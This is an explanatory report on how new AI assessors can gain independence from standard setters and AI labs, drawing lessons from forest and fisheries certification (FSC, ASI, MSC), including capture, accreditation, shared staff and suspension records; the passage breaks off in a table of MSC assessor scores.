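# How new AI assessors can become independent of standard setters and labs: lessons from sustainability certification

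## Why new assessors start out dependent

An assessor is an organisation that checks whether a company, a product or an AI system meets a set of requirements and reports the result. Since the 1990s a large industry of assessors has grown up around timber, fish, palm oil, coffee and cotton. They work under voluntary sustainability standards. *Global governance through voluntary sustainability standards* (Marx, Depoorter and colleagues, 2024) defines these as social, economic or environmental requirements that private companies can choose to adopt. The Forest Stewardship Council, the Marine Stewardship Council and Fairtrade International are among the best known organisations that write these standards.

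A similar industry is now forming around AI. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI invite or pay outside evaluators to test their models, and several US states passed laws in 2026 that give such evaluators a formal role. An assessor is useful only to the extent that people believe its verdicts, and that depends largely on its independence from the organisations around it. A new assessor rarely has much independence, because in a young field the organisations it should be independent of are often the ones that trained its staff, let it into the market and pay its bills.

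### The parts of a scheme

A scheme is a standard together with its assessors, its accreditor, its label and its rules for complaints. The standard setter writes the requirements. The assessed party (a fishery, a plantation, an AI developer) has to meet them, and the assessor checks whether it does. The accreditor decides whether the assessor is competent and impartial, and can suspend it. Outsiders who believe one of these parties has done something wrong can file a complaint. Marx and colleagues describe audits as top-down checks, made before a certificate is issued and at intervals afterwards, and complaints as bottom-up checks, made by people the scheme affects.

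The World Wide Fund for Nature and the food company Unilever set up the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) in the mid-1990s. *Micro-Level Interactions in the Compliance Processes of Transnational Private Governance* (Auld and Renckens, 2018) describes how a fishery gets the MSC label. The fishery can begin with a confidential pre-audit to learn how it would probably score. For the formal audit, it contracts an accredited assessor, which hires assessment staff, usually three to five specialists. They score the fishery on three principles: the health of the fish stock, the wider environmental effects of the fishing, and how the fishery manages itself. Each principle has its own weighted indicators, and the fishery needs an average of at least 80 out of 100 on every principle, so excellent management cannot make up for a depleted stock.

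Stakeholders may then object to the result, in which case an adjudicator reviews their concerns and decides whether the certificate can go ahead. A successful fishery may put the label on its products. It faces a surveillance audit every year and another full assessment, typically after five years. Throughout, the accreditor checks the assessor, not the fishery. The MSC was initially the accreditor but later handed the job to a separate body, Accreditation Services International.

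The fishery seeks certification under pressure from buyers, such as supermarkets that have promised to stock certified fish. No law requires it. The fishery is therefore a customer that picks its own assessor, and every month of delay costs it money because it cannot use the label until the process ends.

### Capture from either side

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) presents a general model for organisations in the assessor's position. Regulation often involves a third party between the rule-maker and the firms it wants to influence. Rule-makers use these intermediaries because they themselves lack expertise, independence, legitimacy or the capacity to work in the field. These qualities can conflict, because an assessor gains expertise and access by spending time close to the firms it checks, and that closeness can weaken its independence.

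A rule-maker or assessor is captured when its decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it should check. Abbott and colleagues define capture more broadly, as any actor in the system dominating another, which lets them trace pressure on an assessor from two directions.

The assessed party influences assessors mainly through money. If it pays for the assessment and can choose among competing assessors, it can threaten to take its business elsewhere, and it needs to find only one lenient assessor. Industries also set up their own friendly intermediaries, such as trade associations. A captured assessor can help the assessed party influence the standard as well as pass the assessment, because rule-makers listen to assessors when they revise a standard and may take the assessed party's wishes for independent expert advice.

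The standard setter's influence comes instead from its authority, since it often creates the assessor's role and decides who may fill it. It may even want an assessor mostly to create an illusion of action, and an assessor under its control may be unable to follow its own professional norms. Abbott and colleagues do not think such control is always harmful, because it can stop an assessor from drifting towards the firms it checks. Changing who pays the assessor does not remove the difficulty, as the new payer also gains some control.

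Assessors also have their own interests. Inspection firms prefer desk audits to field visits, which cost more and give less consistent results, and they press for rules that suit them. *Enriching the RIT framework*, the closing article of the same volume, therefore treats the selection of intermediaries as an important issue in itself. The theory identifies possible failures but doesn't estimate how common each one is. It suggests that protection might come from reputation, rotation of assessors, accreditation, and arrangements in which the rule-maker and assessor watch each other, so that a firm would have to capture both.

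Most schemes begin with organisational independence, a formal separation of ownership, governance and legal identity. Operational independence, which is harder to achieve and to observe, means working without shared staff, money or habits. Auld and Renckens drew this distinction after finding that rival MSC assessors, though separate companies, used some of the same specialists.

### Three ties

An assessor can have its own owners, board and bank account and still have compromising ties to the standard setter, the assessed party and other assessors.

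New assessors first depend on the standard setter for admission. If the standard setter decides who may assess against its rules, an assessor has good reason to stay on friendly terms. Training adds to this dependence, and so does interpretation, because standards leave a great deal open. Auld and Renckens cite a study by Maletz and Tysiachniouk of two Russian forest companies, in which the assessment staff's knowledge, experience and personal disposition affected how the Forest Stewardship Council's generic standards became specific requirements. If the standard setter always settles doubtful readings, the assessor becomes a poor source of criticism of the standard. In AI, the assessed parties have also started to set terms for their own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, has published an outline of how its member firms use third-party assessments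 "where appropriate".

Assessors can depend on the party they assess for fees, selection, access and future jobs. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) found clear precedent in other industries for auditors being compromised because the firms they audited selected, paid or employed them. They also warn against judging an audit by its label rather than the details of the arrangement. By convention, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products, a contractual partner conducts a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body conducts a third-party audit. Yet some people would call a consultant on the company's payroll a third party, while others would deny that such an audit is external at all.

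Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that companies developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what reaches the public. They compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Control over access gives AI developers more power over evaluators, because an evaluator without adequate access to the model and its documentation has little to evaluate.

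The prospect of a job is harder to regulate than a fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and that everyone else involved disclose any equity they have. This rule covers equity that people already hold, but not a salary that an evaluator hopes to earn in two years' time. Some groups are less exposed because they do not depend much on official relationships with developers. In the discussion around *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*, a member of the safety research group Redwood Research wrote that losing those relationships would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

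Shared staff tie assessors to one another. Specialists who move between assessors bring know-how to newcomers, but they also make a second opinion less valuable, since the second assessor may employ the same person as the first, or somebody who learned the trade on the same team. In AI the overlap extends to the developers, through ties that no contract between the organisations would reveal. Kalkar and colleagues cite a study by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that describes evaluators and lab employees as sharing social networks and schools of thought about AI risk, and warns of an ideological "monoculture".

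### The circle at the start of a field

An outside accreditation body could test each assessor's competence and expel the bad ones, but it would need expertise to do so. At the start of a field, the people with that expertise are mostly those who wrote the standard or worked for the firms under assessment. If the accreditor hires them, it takes on their ties, and if it avoids them, it may be unable to tell good work from bad. Adding another layer does not help much because, as Abbott and colleagues point out, an accreditor may itself need accreditation from a higher body, and this can repeat indefinitely.

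New AI assessors still face this dependence. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the labs' own staff and contractors, and they find that there are not yet any criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying evaluators. A year earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) called AI assurance, the broader work of checking AI systems, fragmented and largely ad hoc. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, lists unsettled standards and a shortage of talent among the main obstacles the roadmap identifies.

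Fisheries certification had an advantage here because assessors that join a new private scheme usually have experience with technical and public standards. They already know how to run an audit and need to learn only the subject. There is also some evidence that people can learn assessment without spending years in the industry. Auld and Renckens cite research by Toffel, Short and Ouellet on factory audits in 47 countries. Assessment staff with more skills training recorded more labour violations, while years spent at an audit organisation made no statistically significant difference. The finding may not carry over to AI, because a locked fire exit is easier to recognise than a dangerous capability in a language model. Still, it is a reason to think that new assessors can become less dependent on the labs once somebody else offers the training.

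*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) gave an early statement of the problem for AI. It begins with the object of the audit, which could be a system's purpose and data, how its developer built and tested it, or the developer's management practices, for which the international standard ISO 42001 exists. Nobody had settled which of these auditors should examine or what result should count as a pass. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) has a pass mark of 80 out of 100, whereas Faveri, Auld and Renckens could only ask whether an AI system should pass at 50%, 80% or 81%.

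Auditors are scarce partly because it is hard to train people for an undefined task. Demand already exceeded supply in 2024, and experienced auditors had to learn to audit AI while AI was changing their ordinary work. According to the essay, this scarcity makes audits slower and more expensive.

The third risk it raises, competition, mainly concerns the bodies that train and credential auditors. The International Association of Privacy Professionals had just launched an AI governance certification, and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association had just launched a certificate programme for auditors. If more such bodies compete, the cheapest and fastest credential may attract the most customers. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), published by the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, had already described the related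 danger that unfounded certificates would damage trust in sound ones. Competition may also make assessors more lenient, but this is less certain, and the fisheries data are only suggestive.

Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. That seems right, though whoever writes the requirements will also need expertise, and will have to find it in the same small pool of people. They also suggest that governments could, as a bare minimum, require assessments without specifying the contents. This suggestion is weaker because it would create demand for auditors before anyone had defined the job, which would strongly favor the race to the bottom that Faveri and colleagues fear.

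### Why certification, and where the comparison gives way

The case for comparing AI with sustainability rests on "credence properties", which Matus and Veale (2022) describe in *Certification systems for machine learning* as qualities that a buyer has great difficulty observing. A shopper cannot taste whether a fish came from a healthy stock, and a business that licenses a model cannot see how the developer collected the training data. Both have to rely on someone else who has checked. Matus and Veale contrast this with networking standards, which largely enforce themselves because a device that ignores them cannot join the network. A model, however, can run perfectly well even if its training data was badly sourced.

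AI assessment and sustainability certification also have similar institutions. In both, private bodies write many of the standards, assessed parties pay many of the assessors, and participation has mostly been voluntary, although Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. Still, certification is not a model to copy in full. Marx and colleagues conclude that no sector, region or scheme has consistently met its stated objectives, though many schemes have improved particular outcomes. Raji and colleagues are more critical of audits of companies' environmental and social records, where vague criteria can turn an audit into a rubber stamp. Certification is useful here mainly because people have had time to study its conflicts of interest and try to fix them.

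The comparison with sustainability certification is weakest on speed. An MSC certificate typically runs for five years, while leading AI labs release a new model about every two months, by the count Kalkar and colleagues use. Safeguards can change even faster. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, could not properly test the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the problem was fixed.

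Evidence in AI is also more secret. Auld and Renckens could compare assessors across 312 fisheries because they had the MSC's audit reports. By contrast, when AVERI, an organisation that designs audits of frontier AI, tested Google's Gemini, the two sides used secure hardware to hide the test questions from Google and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and that no safety score for Gemini became public. There are good reasons for this secrecy, including protecting the test, but outsiders cannot judge an assessor whose findings they never see, and a complaint system has little evidence to use.

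Finally, only a few firms build frontier models. An evaluator that offends a leading lab may therefore lose a large part of its income, along with the access that keeps its staff competent, while an assessor that offends one fishery loses one client among hundreds. Intertek, for years the busiest MSC assessor, gave up fishery assessments in 2015 and carried on with its other inspection work. A small group that evaluates only frontier models has no other business to rely on.

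## Forest certification: moving accreditation out of the standard setter

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) started in 1993, the year after the Rio Earth Summit, and published its principles for good forestry in 1994. For roughly its first decade, FSC both set the standard and decided which assessors could certify forests in its name. In 2005 it handed accreditation to a new company, Assurance Services International (ASI), which it still owns. Forestry therefore offers about twenty years of experience with an accreditor that is legally separate from the standard setter but owned by it, a compromise that a new AI scheme could easily adopt.

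### The pressure to grow

FSC's early assessors included Scientific Certification Systems, an American company; the Soil Association, a British organic farming charity; and SGS, a multinational inspection firm. SGS had the most business. At its peak, SGS's FSC programme covered close to half of all FSC-certified forest, according to Preferred by Nature, a rival assessor.

FSC had a conflict of interest even if everyone acted in good faith. Shops care about a timber label only if there is enough labelled timber to stock, so FSC needed assessors to certify a lot of forest. Forest managers paid the assessors and could switch to a competitor. If FSC suspended an assessor for being too lenient, it would slow its own growth and cast doubt on the certificates that assessor had already issued. When one firm has certified nearly half the forests, suspending it would threaten the whole label. An accreditor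 that charges assessors, as ASI now does, has a further reason to hesitate, because it loses the fees of any assessor it expels.

Counsell and Loraas (2002) argued in *Trading in Credibility* that these pressures had already corrupted the system. They wrote the report for the Rainforest Foundation, which supports the indigenous peoples of the rainforests. It grew out of a seminar in London in October 2001, where 22 people from 13 countries compared their experiences of FSC. Its nine case studies include ones from Brazil, Thailand, Indonesia and Ireland. Green Building Advisor's *Greenwashed Timber* describes Simon Counsell as an early proponent of forest certification.

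According to Counsell and Loraas, assessors had certified forest managers who seriously breached FSC's principles and the assessors' own requirements. Assessors also interpreted the principles differently, and some of their checklists omitted parts of them, so the meaning of the label depended on who had done the audit. FSC had not defined which failings ruled out a certificate, and assessors could issue one with conditions attached and leave the problems to be fixed later. FSC was also pursuing fast growth without first working out how much forest in each target country could legitimately qualify. It had no working procedure for disciplining assessors.

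The Rainforest Foundation chose the case studies to illustrate problems, so they cannot show how common bad certificates were. The argument about sanctions does not depend on that number, because if FSC had no way to discipline a lenient assessor, it could not have corrected bad certificates whether they were few or many.

Counsell and Loraas wanted to abolish the system of competing assessors. Forest managers would apply to FSC's secretariat and pay it directly. The secretariat would appoint the assessment staff, subject to approval by a national working group, and make the final decision. Each year outside evaluators would re-examine a sample of its decisions. In another version of Counsell's proposal, FSC would hire the assessors under contract and withhold payment from those that did poor work. He expected the assessors to resist fiercely.

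Either plan would have ended payments from loggers to assessors, but it would also have given FSC more power without reducing FSC's interest in growth. Under the full plan, FSC would have overseen the standard, picked the staff, taken the fee and issued the certificate. Counsell and Loraas recognised that their model needed careful safeguards, but the outside evaluators they proposed would have reported to FSC's board.

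FSC chose almost the opposite reform. It kept the competing assessors and the fees they collect from forest managers, and moved the accreditor instead.

### A separate company with the same owner

In *Celebrating FSC's partnership with Assurance Services International* (2026), FSC dates the new accreditor to 2005. People took some time to see the two organisations as separate, perhaps even within FSC. In a policy document, FSC (2009) still listed accreditation among the services it provided.

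ASI North America's *Governance* describes a group of two companies, the original German one and an American sister, and names FSC's membership association, FSC A.C., as the group's owner. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025), the rulebook for its assessors, calls ASI an "independent third party". It defines "FSC" as all the operating entities that the association owns, except ASI.

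ASI has some protection from its owner. The American company has a supervisory board, and a committee of experts makes its accreditation decisions. ASI also works for other schemes, including fisheries and palm oil schemes, so FSC is not its only source of business. But FSC writes ASI's contract, sets its performance targets and evaluates it against them every year. The evaluation covers how many of its planned assessments ASI completed, how many nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) it found at each assessor, and what the assessors think of ASI. Asking assessors whether ASI's staff turn up prepared is sensible, but less so if the assessors can use their answers to punish a strict accreditor.

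Assessors also pay ASI. ASI North America's *The ASI Two-Tier Assurance Program* describes two payment arrangements, an annual service fee that covers ASI's assessments and a regular fee schedule. ASI North America's own accreditation fee, which it has waived for 2025 and 2026, is $1,000 a year plus $500 for each type of certification. FSC also commissions some work from ASI, such as an investigation in Peru into the protection of Indigenous peoples living in isolation.

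ASI takes money from the assessors it supervises, but this puts less pressure on it than assessors face from the forest managers who pay them. A forest manager who dislikes an assessor's verdict can hire another one, whereas every assessor needs ASI's accreditation to issue FSC certificates and would have to leave FSC to escape its verdict. ASI could still be lenient for fear of losing a large assessor altogether, and FSC would share that fear.

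### How ASI watches and punishes

ASI checks assessors in several ways. In a witness assessment, ASI's staff accompany an assessor's team and watch it work. In a compliance assessment, they visit a certified company to see whether the assessor did its job there. A compliance assessment can serve as a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of an assessment to test whether the first report was true. It should be harder to prepare for than a witness assessment, where the team knows it is being watched. ASI also makes some visits unannounced, compares sellers' records of timber sales with buyers' records, and has collected wood samples for isotope tests that help show where a tree grew.

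An ASI report on *SCS Global Services* (2025), an assessor that operates worldwide, describes a five-day compliance assessment in the Australian state of Victoria, from June 30 to July 4, 2025. A technical reviewer checked the draft report in August, and ASI finished it at the end of that month. This is far more supervision than Counsell and Loraas described in 2002, but it still covers only a sample of an assessor's work.

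When ASI finds serious problems, it can suspend an assessor for a region, a type of certification, or both. In June 2014 it suspended Bureau Veritas, another multinational inspection company, from forest management certification in North and South America, where the company had 37 valid certificates in four countries, according to FSC Canada (2014). Midland's *ASI Has Suspended Holzforschung Austria from Issuing FSC CoC Accreditation* (2016) reports that ASI suspended that assessor worldwide from October 21, 2016, after it failed to resolve major nonconformities. The suspension covered chain-of-custody certification, which follows wood from the forest through the companies that process and sell it.

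ASI has also suspended Preferred by Nature, the rival that reported SGS's market share. Preferred by Nature traces the suspension, which applied in Russia, to a compliance assessment in Siberia in September 2016. ASI set three conditions for resuming normal business. ASI suspended another assessor, BM TRADA, from February 10 to September 14, 2020. According to FSC UK's *ASI suspends BM TRADA* (2020), a witness assessment the year before had found nonconformities that BM TRADA had missed at a client, and ASI was not satisfied with BM TRADA's response.

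Some cases concerned assessors' independence or honesty. After an unannounced check in India, ASI suspended Russian Register there for a serious breach of the rules on impartiality, according to FSC Asia Pacific's *ASI suspends the accreditation of Russian Register for chain of custody certification*. In December 2024 ASI suspended an assessor after finding evidence of "ghost audits", audits that exist only on paper.

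A suspension is milder than it sounds, because the assessor can usually carry on with annual audits for its existing clients. It therefore keeps the income from those clients, including companies it may have certified too easily. It can't sign new clients during the suspension, which typically lasts up to six months, though ASI can extend it. Bureau Veritas's 37 certificates stayed valid as long as it dealt with the problems in time.

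FSC has a practical reason for this mildness. If an assessor loses its accreditation for a country, its clients there have six months to find another assessor or lose their certificates. A severe sanction therefore punishes careful forest managers along with the careless assessor, and it could shrink FSC's certified area. SGS, the early market leader, avoided even a formal suspension from new forest management work. TTJ's *SGS South Africa FSC certificate suspension* reported that, after ASI's audits documented a number of nonconformities, SGS adopted an open-ended moratorium on new certificates, which FSC called a "business decision". SGS kept serving its existing clients. It may have adopted the moratorium just before it would have been suspended, in which case the two differed little in practice.

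ASI went much further in Myanmar, where over two years it assessed every assessor and found serious risks that certified companies were breaking FSC's labour requirements. According to FSC Asia Pacific's *Update on the implementation of the Core Labour Requirements in Myanmar*, ASI sanctioned the assessors and most of the certified companies ended up suspended, but the risks remained, so ASI decided to remove Myanmar from every assessor's accreditation. The decision shows that FSC and ASI will sometimes give up certificates, although a country that supplies a large share of the world's certified timber would be a harder test of their willingness to do so.

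ASI has thus fixed the weakness that Counsell and Loraas documented most convincingly, the lack of effective discipline for assessors. But the forest manager still picks and pays the assessor. In a 2008 interview, three years after ASI's creation, Counsell was still calling for FSC to break that link. Mongabay's *Simon Counsell responds to an interview from the forest certification group* (2008) gives the example of Slovakia's state forestry company, which lost a certificate from the Soil Association because of poor management and then got a new one from SGS. The company's forests may have improved in between, or it may have looked for a more lenient assessor.

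FSC's current rules make such a switch more visible. A company must now tell its assessor about any forestry certificate it has held or applied for in the previous five years, so the new assessor at least knows whom to ask. Fairtrade instead kept a single assessor when it moved its auditing into a separate company, FLOCERT, in 2003. A producer that fails its audit therefore cannot try another assessor under the same label. But there are no other assessors' decisions to compare with FLOCERT's, and a scheme with one assessor cannot suspend it without halting certification, whereas FSC can suspend assessors partly because it has others.

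### What happened to the decisions

The best test of the reform would compare assessors' decisions on similar forests before and after 2005, but the available evidence is less direct. FSC reports that ASI has found fewer major nonconformities at assessors over the past decade, and takes this as a sign of sustained improvement. That may be right, but over the same period ASI moved to risk-based oversight, which concentrates checks where it expects problems. This changes which assessors ASI visits and how often, so the earlier and later counts are not quite comparable.

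Piketty, Garcia-Drigo, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Making international standards more credible*, studied how much FSC's standards leave to judgement. The international standard has ten principles and 70 criteria, and each country's version breaks these down into indicators, more than 150 in all. The researchers counted an indicator as open to interpretation if two members of assessment staff could reach opposite verdicts on the same situation. In the seven countries they examined, between 10% and 30% of the indicators fit this definition, depending on the national standard.

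One such indicator requires companies to respect every binding international agreement that their country has signed, on subjects from endangered species to labour. No audit team could fully check this, so the result depends on which agreements the auditors know well. Another, from the Brazilian Amazon, requires workers and local people to know why forest management matters, but does not specify what counts as proof. If a company has handed out leaflets but the villagers remember nothing, one team could pass it and another fail it. A separate accreditor can do little about this, because neither team has broken a rule.

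Piketty and colleagues also reviewed 516 audit reports on 78 forestry companies. Under FSC's rules, an assessor can grant a certificate despite minor nonconformities, but the company has to correct them within a year or they become major. The number of minor nonconformities fell steadily at only seven of the 78 companies, though one would expect it to fall as companies improve. At one company in Southeast Asia, a full audit in 2012 recorded one minor nonconformity, and the next full audit, in 2017, recorded 28. The company's forestry may have deteriorated, or the second audit team may have looked harder.

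In Gabon and Cameroon, companies kept failing an indicator on workers' health and hygiene, but for different reasons. A company might have a problem with its food shop one year, poor water the next and unrecorded overtime after that. Each problem counted as new and minor, so the company kept its certificate. Counsell and Loraas had made a similar complaint in 2002, and this happened under ASI's supervision. Piketty and colleagues explain that ASI mostly checks how assessors decide whether a company conforms, and does not systematically look for recurring failures. Isabel Garcia-Drigo, one of Piketty's co-authors, has audited forests under FSC since 2005, so the criticism comes partly from inside the system.

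Outsiders are poorly placed to catch assessors' mistakes that ASI misses. Public audit reports explain why a company failed an indicator but not why it passed one. Yet under FSC's rules, anyone who complains to an assessor is expected to give their name and evidence for each part of the complaint. A village that believes an assessor was wrong to pass a logging company must therefore challenge the decision without seeing the reasoning behind it. FSC lists dispute handling among the areas where assessors still need attention.

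The suspensions show that Earthsight, an investigative group, went too far when it argued, after its work on illegal timber from Ukraine, that FSC neither identifies assessors' failures nor deals with them. Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, called its controls "robust, solid, and continuously being developed" and said that stakeholders point FSC to problems and make it act. That is a reasonable defence of FSC's willingness to respond, but it also implies that FSC relies on outsiders to find bad certificates, which assessors and ASI are paid to do.

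The tropical timber association ATIBT (2025) has also complained about audits by people without the relevant expertise and about inconsistent use of the standards. In 2025 it promoted a motion for FSC's members to vote on, calling for better training and closer supervision through ASI. The motion does not appear in FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, which lists the motions that passed.

Accreditation has not made people trust all assessors equally. Auld and Renckens summarise McDermott's 2012 study of British Columbia, where six assessors had FSC accreditation. Stakeholders disagreed about which of the six to trust, and their trust depended more on a sense of shared values than on perceived competence. An accreditor can test competence but cannot make an assessor share a community's values. Trust may also be a poor measure of quality, because people may trust an assessor for sharing their views rather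 than for doing careful work. AI evaluators could likewise fail to win the trust of people who distrust the labs, however well they test models.

### Accreditors that FSC does not own

For a long time the main outside check on ASI came from ISEAL, a global association for sustainability standards. ISEAL Alliance's *ISEAL Assurance Code* (2012) covers how a scheme should oversee its assessors, including the competence of the overseers and on-site appraisal. It also covers fraud and complaints. FSC rewrote its requirements for assessors in 2015 to conform with the code. ISEAL also has ASI independently assessed as one of its members, according to ISEAL's *Assurance Services International*. This is a useful check on ASI's methods but a weaker one on its independence from standard setters, because ISEAL is largely an association of standard setters.

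A bigger change is now under way, partly because of European law. EU Regulation 765/2008 provides the framework for national accreditors, such as Germany's DAkkS, and ASI is bringing them in through a two-tier system. A first-tier accreditor accredits the assessor under ISO/IEC 17065, the general international standard for organisations that certify products, and ASI continues to supervise the assessor's work for FSC. DAkkS, Italy's Accredia and Britain's UKAS have signed agreements to take part. FSC's new rulebook, in force since October 2025, makes the two-tier system compulsory and gives assessors until the end of March 2027 to adapt.

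FSC still controls much of the first tier. ASI's American company, which dates from 2021, does this work for assessors outside Europe, and for European assessors until the national accreditors have finished reviewing the schemes. The American and German companies share procedures, computer systems and assessment teams. Auld and Renckens's distinction between organisational and operational independence fits this case well, because there are two legal entities but an assessor deals with the same people as before.

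The national accreditors have already had some effect, however. DAkkS reviewed FSC's certification requirements and sent FSC a report in January 2026 that listed nonconformities. FSC's 2026 consultation notice describes two draft corrections, one of which would set a minimum duration for forest management audits. Time in the forest is expensive, so assessors that compete on price have a reason to cut it. ASI had by then supervised FSC's assessors for twenty years, but it mainly checked whether they followed FSC's rules, while DAkkS examined the rules themselves.

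FSC and ASI have also disagreed about those rules. FSC requires every chain-of-custody assessor to cover controlled wood, which is uncertified wood that meets a lower set of requirements, but ASI had been allowing some assessors to leave it out. In October 2025 FSC began work on an instruction to end these exceptions, according to FSC Australia & New Zealand's *Consultation on Advice Note on including controlled wood* (2025). Here FSC, as ASI's owner, was pushing it to be stricter through a public consultation, but FSC could use the same authority to restrain ASI if it became inconveniently strict. FSC's members voted in 2022 for formal rules for the relationship between the two organisations, and FSC started drafting them in December 2025.

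## Fisheries certification: a small pool of assessors and shared staff

The MSC shares its accreditor, ASI, with the FSC. ASI can check whether an assessor follows the rules, but it has little influence over how many assessors compete for fisheries or where they find their staff. Auld and Renckens studied both questions, using data on all 312 fisheries that sought MSC certification between 1999 and November 2015. For each fishery, they recorded the assessor, its team members, the scores, any objections and how long the audit took.

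The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) scheme was running before it had an accredited assessor. The first audit began in 1999. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) reports that the MSC first let a fishery use its logo in March 2000. The first assessors gained accreditation only in January 2001. Auld and Renckens think accreditation probably ran alongside the first audits. This is hard to avoid in a new field, because an accreditor needs some work to examine before it can judge who does it well, but it means that assessors issued the first certificates before their own vetting was complete.

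### A rush of clients

Before 2006 only 33 fisheries had started an audit, about five a year. In October 2005 Greenpeace UK began publicly shaming supermarkets over the fish they sold, and a few months later Walmart and its British affiliate ASDA promised to buy MSC-certified fish. Greenpeace hadn't asked for this and had doubts about the MSC, but buying certified fish was a quick way for supermarkets to respond. Between 2006 and 2015 another 279 fisheries started audits, almost 28 a year. At some points in 2011, auditors were assessing 111 fisheries at once.

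Assessors followed the clients. Auld and Renckens list fifteen: five gained accreditation in 2001, six between 2006 and 2008, two in 2010 and one in 2016, and one has no recorded accreditation date. Three of them did most of the 312 audits. Moody Marine, which the inspection company Intertek acquired in 2011, did 116 (37%). Food Certification International, later called Acoura Marine, did 47 (15%), and SCS, which also certifies forests, did 32 (10%). Five of the fifteen assessors did five audits or fewer.

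The Herfindahl index measures this kind of concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so a single assessor with all the work would give an index of 1, and fifteen equal assessors would give about 0.07. The counts in Auld and Renckens give

(116² + 47² + 32² + … + 1²) / 312² = 18,592 / 97,344 ≈ 0.19.

The reciprocal of the index is a little over five, so the market was about as concentrated as one with five assessors of equal size. Moody bought a smaller assessor, Tavel, in 2010, and counting the two as one company raises the index to 0.21.

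A figure for the whole period also understates how dominant Moody was at its peak. In September 2008 it held 75% of the active audits. That share alone puts the index above 0.56, which is more concentrated than a market split equally between two assessors. "Near-monopoly" therefore seems a more accurate description of the market in 2008 than Auld and Renckens's "duopoly". Moody's share then fell to 60% in May 2010 and 47% in February 2011, when Food Certification had 20%. By 2015 the three leading assessors had similar amounts of work, and at the end of that year Intertek left.

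The accreditor therefore had the same problem in 2008 that FSC had with SGS. Suspending Moody would have stopped most of the audits under way while supermarkets were waiting for the fish.

### The same people on rival teams

Fifteen assessors used 281 assessment staff. Of these, 54 worked for at least two assessors, including five who worked for four and two who worked for five. The average assessor employed six people who also worked for its rivals at some point.

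These figures understate the overlap, because some of the people who moved worked on many audits. Audit teams averaged 3.72 members, so the 312 audits had roughly 1,160 places, and the three busiest people filled 116 of them. One took part in 52 of Moody's 116 audits, two of Food Certification's and one by the Norwegian company DNV. Another worked on 25 of Food Certification's 47 audits, nine of Moody's and one of SGS's. The third did 16 audits for Moody and ten of DNV's 23. A fishery that moved from Moody to one of its main competitors therefore had a fair chance of being audited by someone it already knew.

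Moody, Food Certification and DNV were organisationally independent of one another, but that couldn't prevent them from sharing errors when specialists moved between them. Scoring a fishery depends heavily on expert judgement, and a specialist who has decided how much evidence on seabird deaths is enough for a score of 80 will probably apply the same threshold for the next employer. If the threshold is too low, both employers will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

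New assessors relied on people who had worked for other assessors to get started. Food Certification began four audits in 2007, and one person who had worked on two Moody audits was on all four teams. The members of MRAG's first team, in December 2007, had between them worked on six audits for Moody and two for SCS. DNV staffed its first audit, in August 2008, entirely with people new to the MSC, but for its second and third it relied heavily on people from Moody, including one who had done 15 audits.

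Auld and Renckens see benefits in this too. Newcomers could learn from their rivals' early mistakes, and they enlarged the pool of assessors by bringing in new people. Bureau Veritas, like DNV, used a team with no MSC experience for its first audit, and some people who started at DNV later worked for Moody, the established assessor.

A company that trains a new assessor may lose that person to a rival, which gets the training for nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, and if they all do, the pool of assessors stays small. Contracts that stop people from leaving would protect the investment, but they would also stop skills from spreading. It would make more sense for the scheme to pay for some of the training, although the standard setter would then have more influence over how assessors think.

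Auld and Renckens show that people moved between employers, but not that these moves made assessors' verdicts more alike. One could test this by comparing the scores that the same specialist gave under different employers with those given by colleagues who did not move.

The overlap extends to the people who review assessors' work. The MSC requires outside scientists to review each assessment report. MSC's *How we meet best practice* lists Bob Trumble, who had recently retired as head of the MSC programme at the assessor MRAG Americas, among those who check the quality of these reviews. Trumble can recognise a weak report, but he also spent years working for a company that writes such assessments. In 2011 the MSC commissioned MRAG to study whether certification improves fisheries, so a company that earns money from the scheme was evaluating it. The results were not especially favourable to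 the scheme. Christian and colleagues report that only 9% of fisheries rose from a score below 80 to 80 or more on the health of their fish stock. Another 9% fell below 80, a decline MRAG attributed to changes in the scoring method.

### High scores, slow audits and the choice of assessor

A fishery chooses its assessor and presumably wants a good score quickly. Christian and colleagues argue that this leads assessors to score generously. At the time of their review, a certification typically cost between $15,000 and $120,000. An assessor that fails a client also loses the income from later audits. The yearly audits of Alaska's large salmon fishery used to cost $75,000.

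Auld and Renckens could look for signs of this in the scores and durations. They give averages for the main assessors.

| Assessor | Score, audits begun before 2007 | Score, from 2006 onward | Days to complete, 2006–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody / Intertek | 88.1 | 86.7 | 864 |
| SCS | 86.3 | 86.6 | 566 |
| Food Certification / Acoura | – | 84.9 | 555 |
| SGS | 83.4 | – | – |

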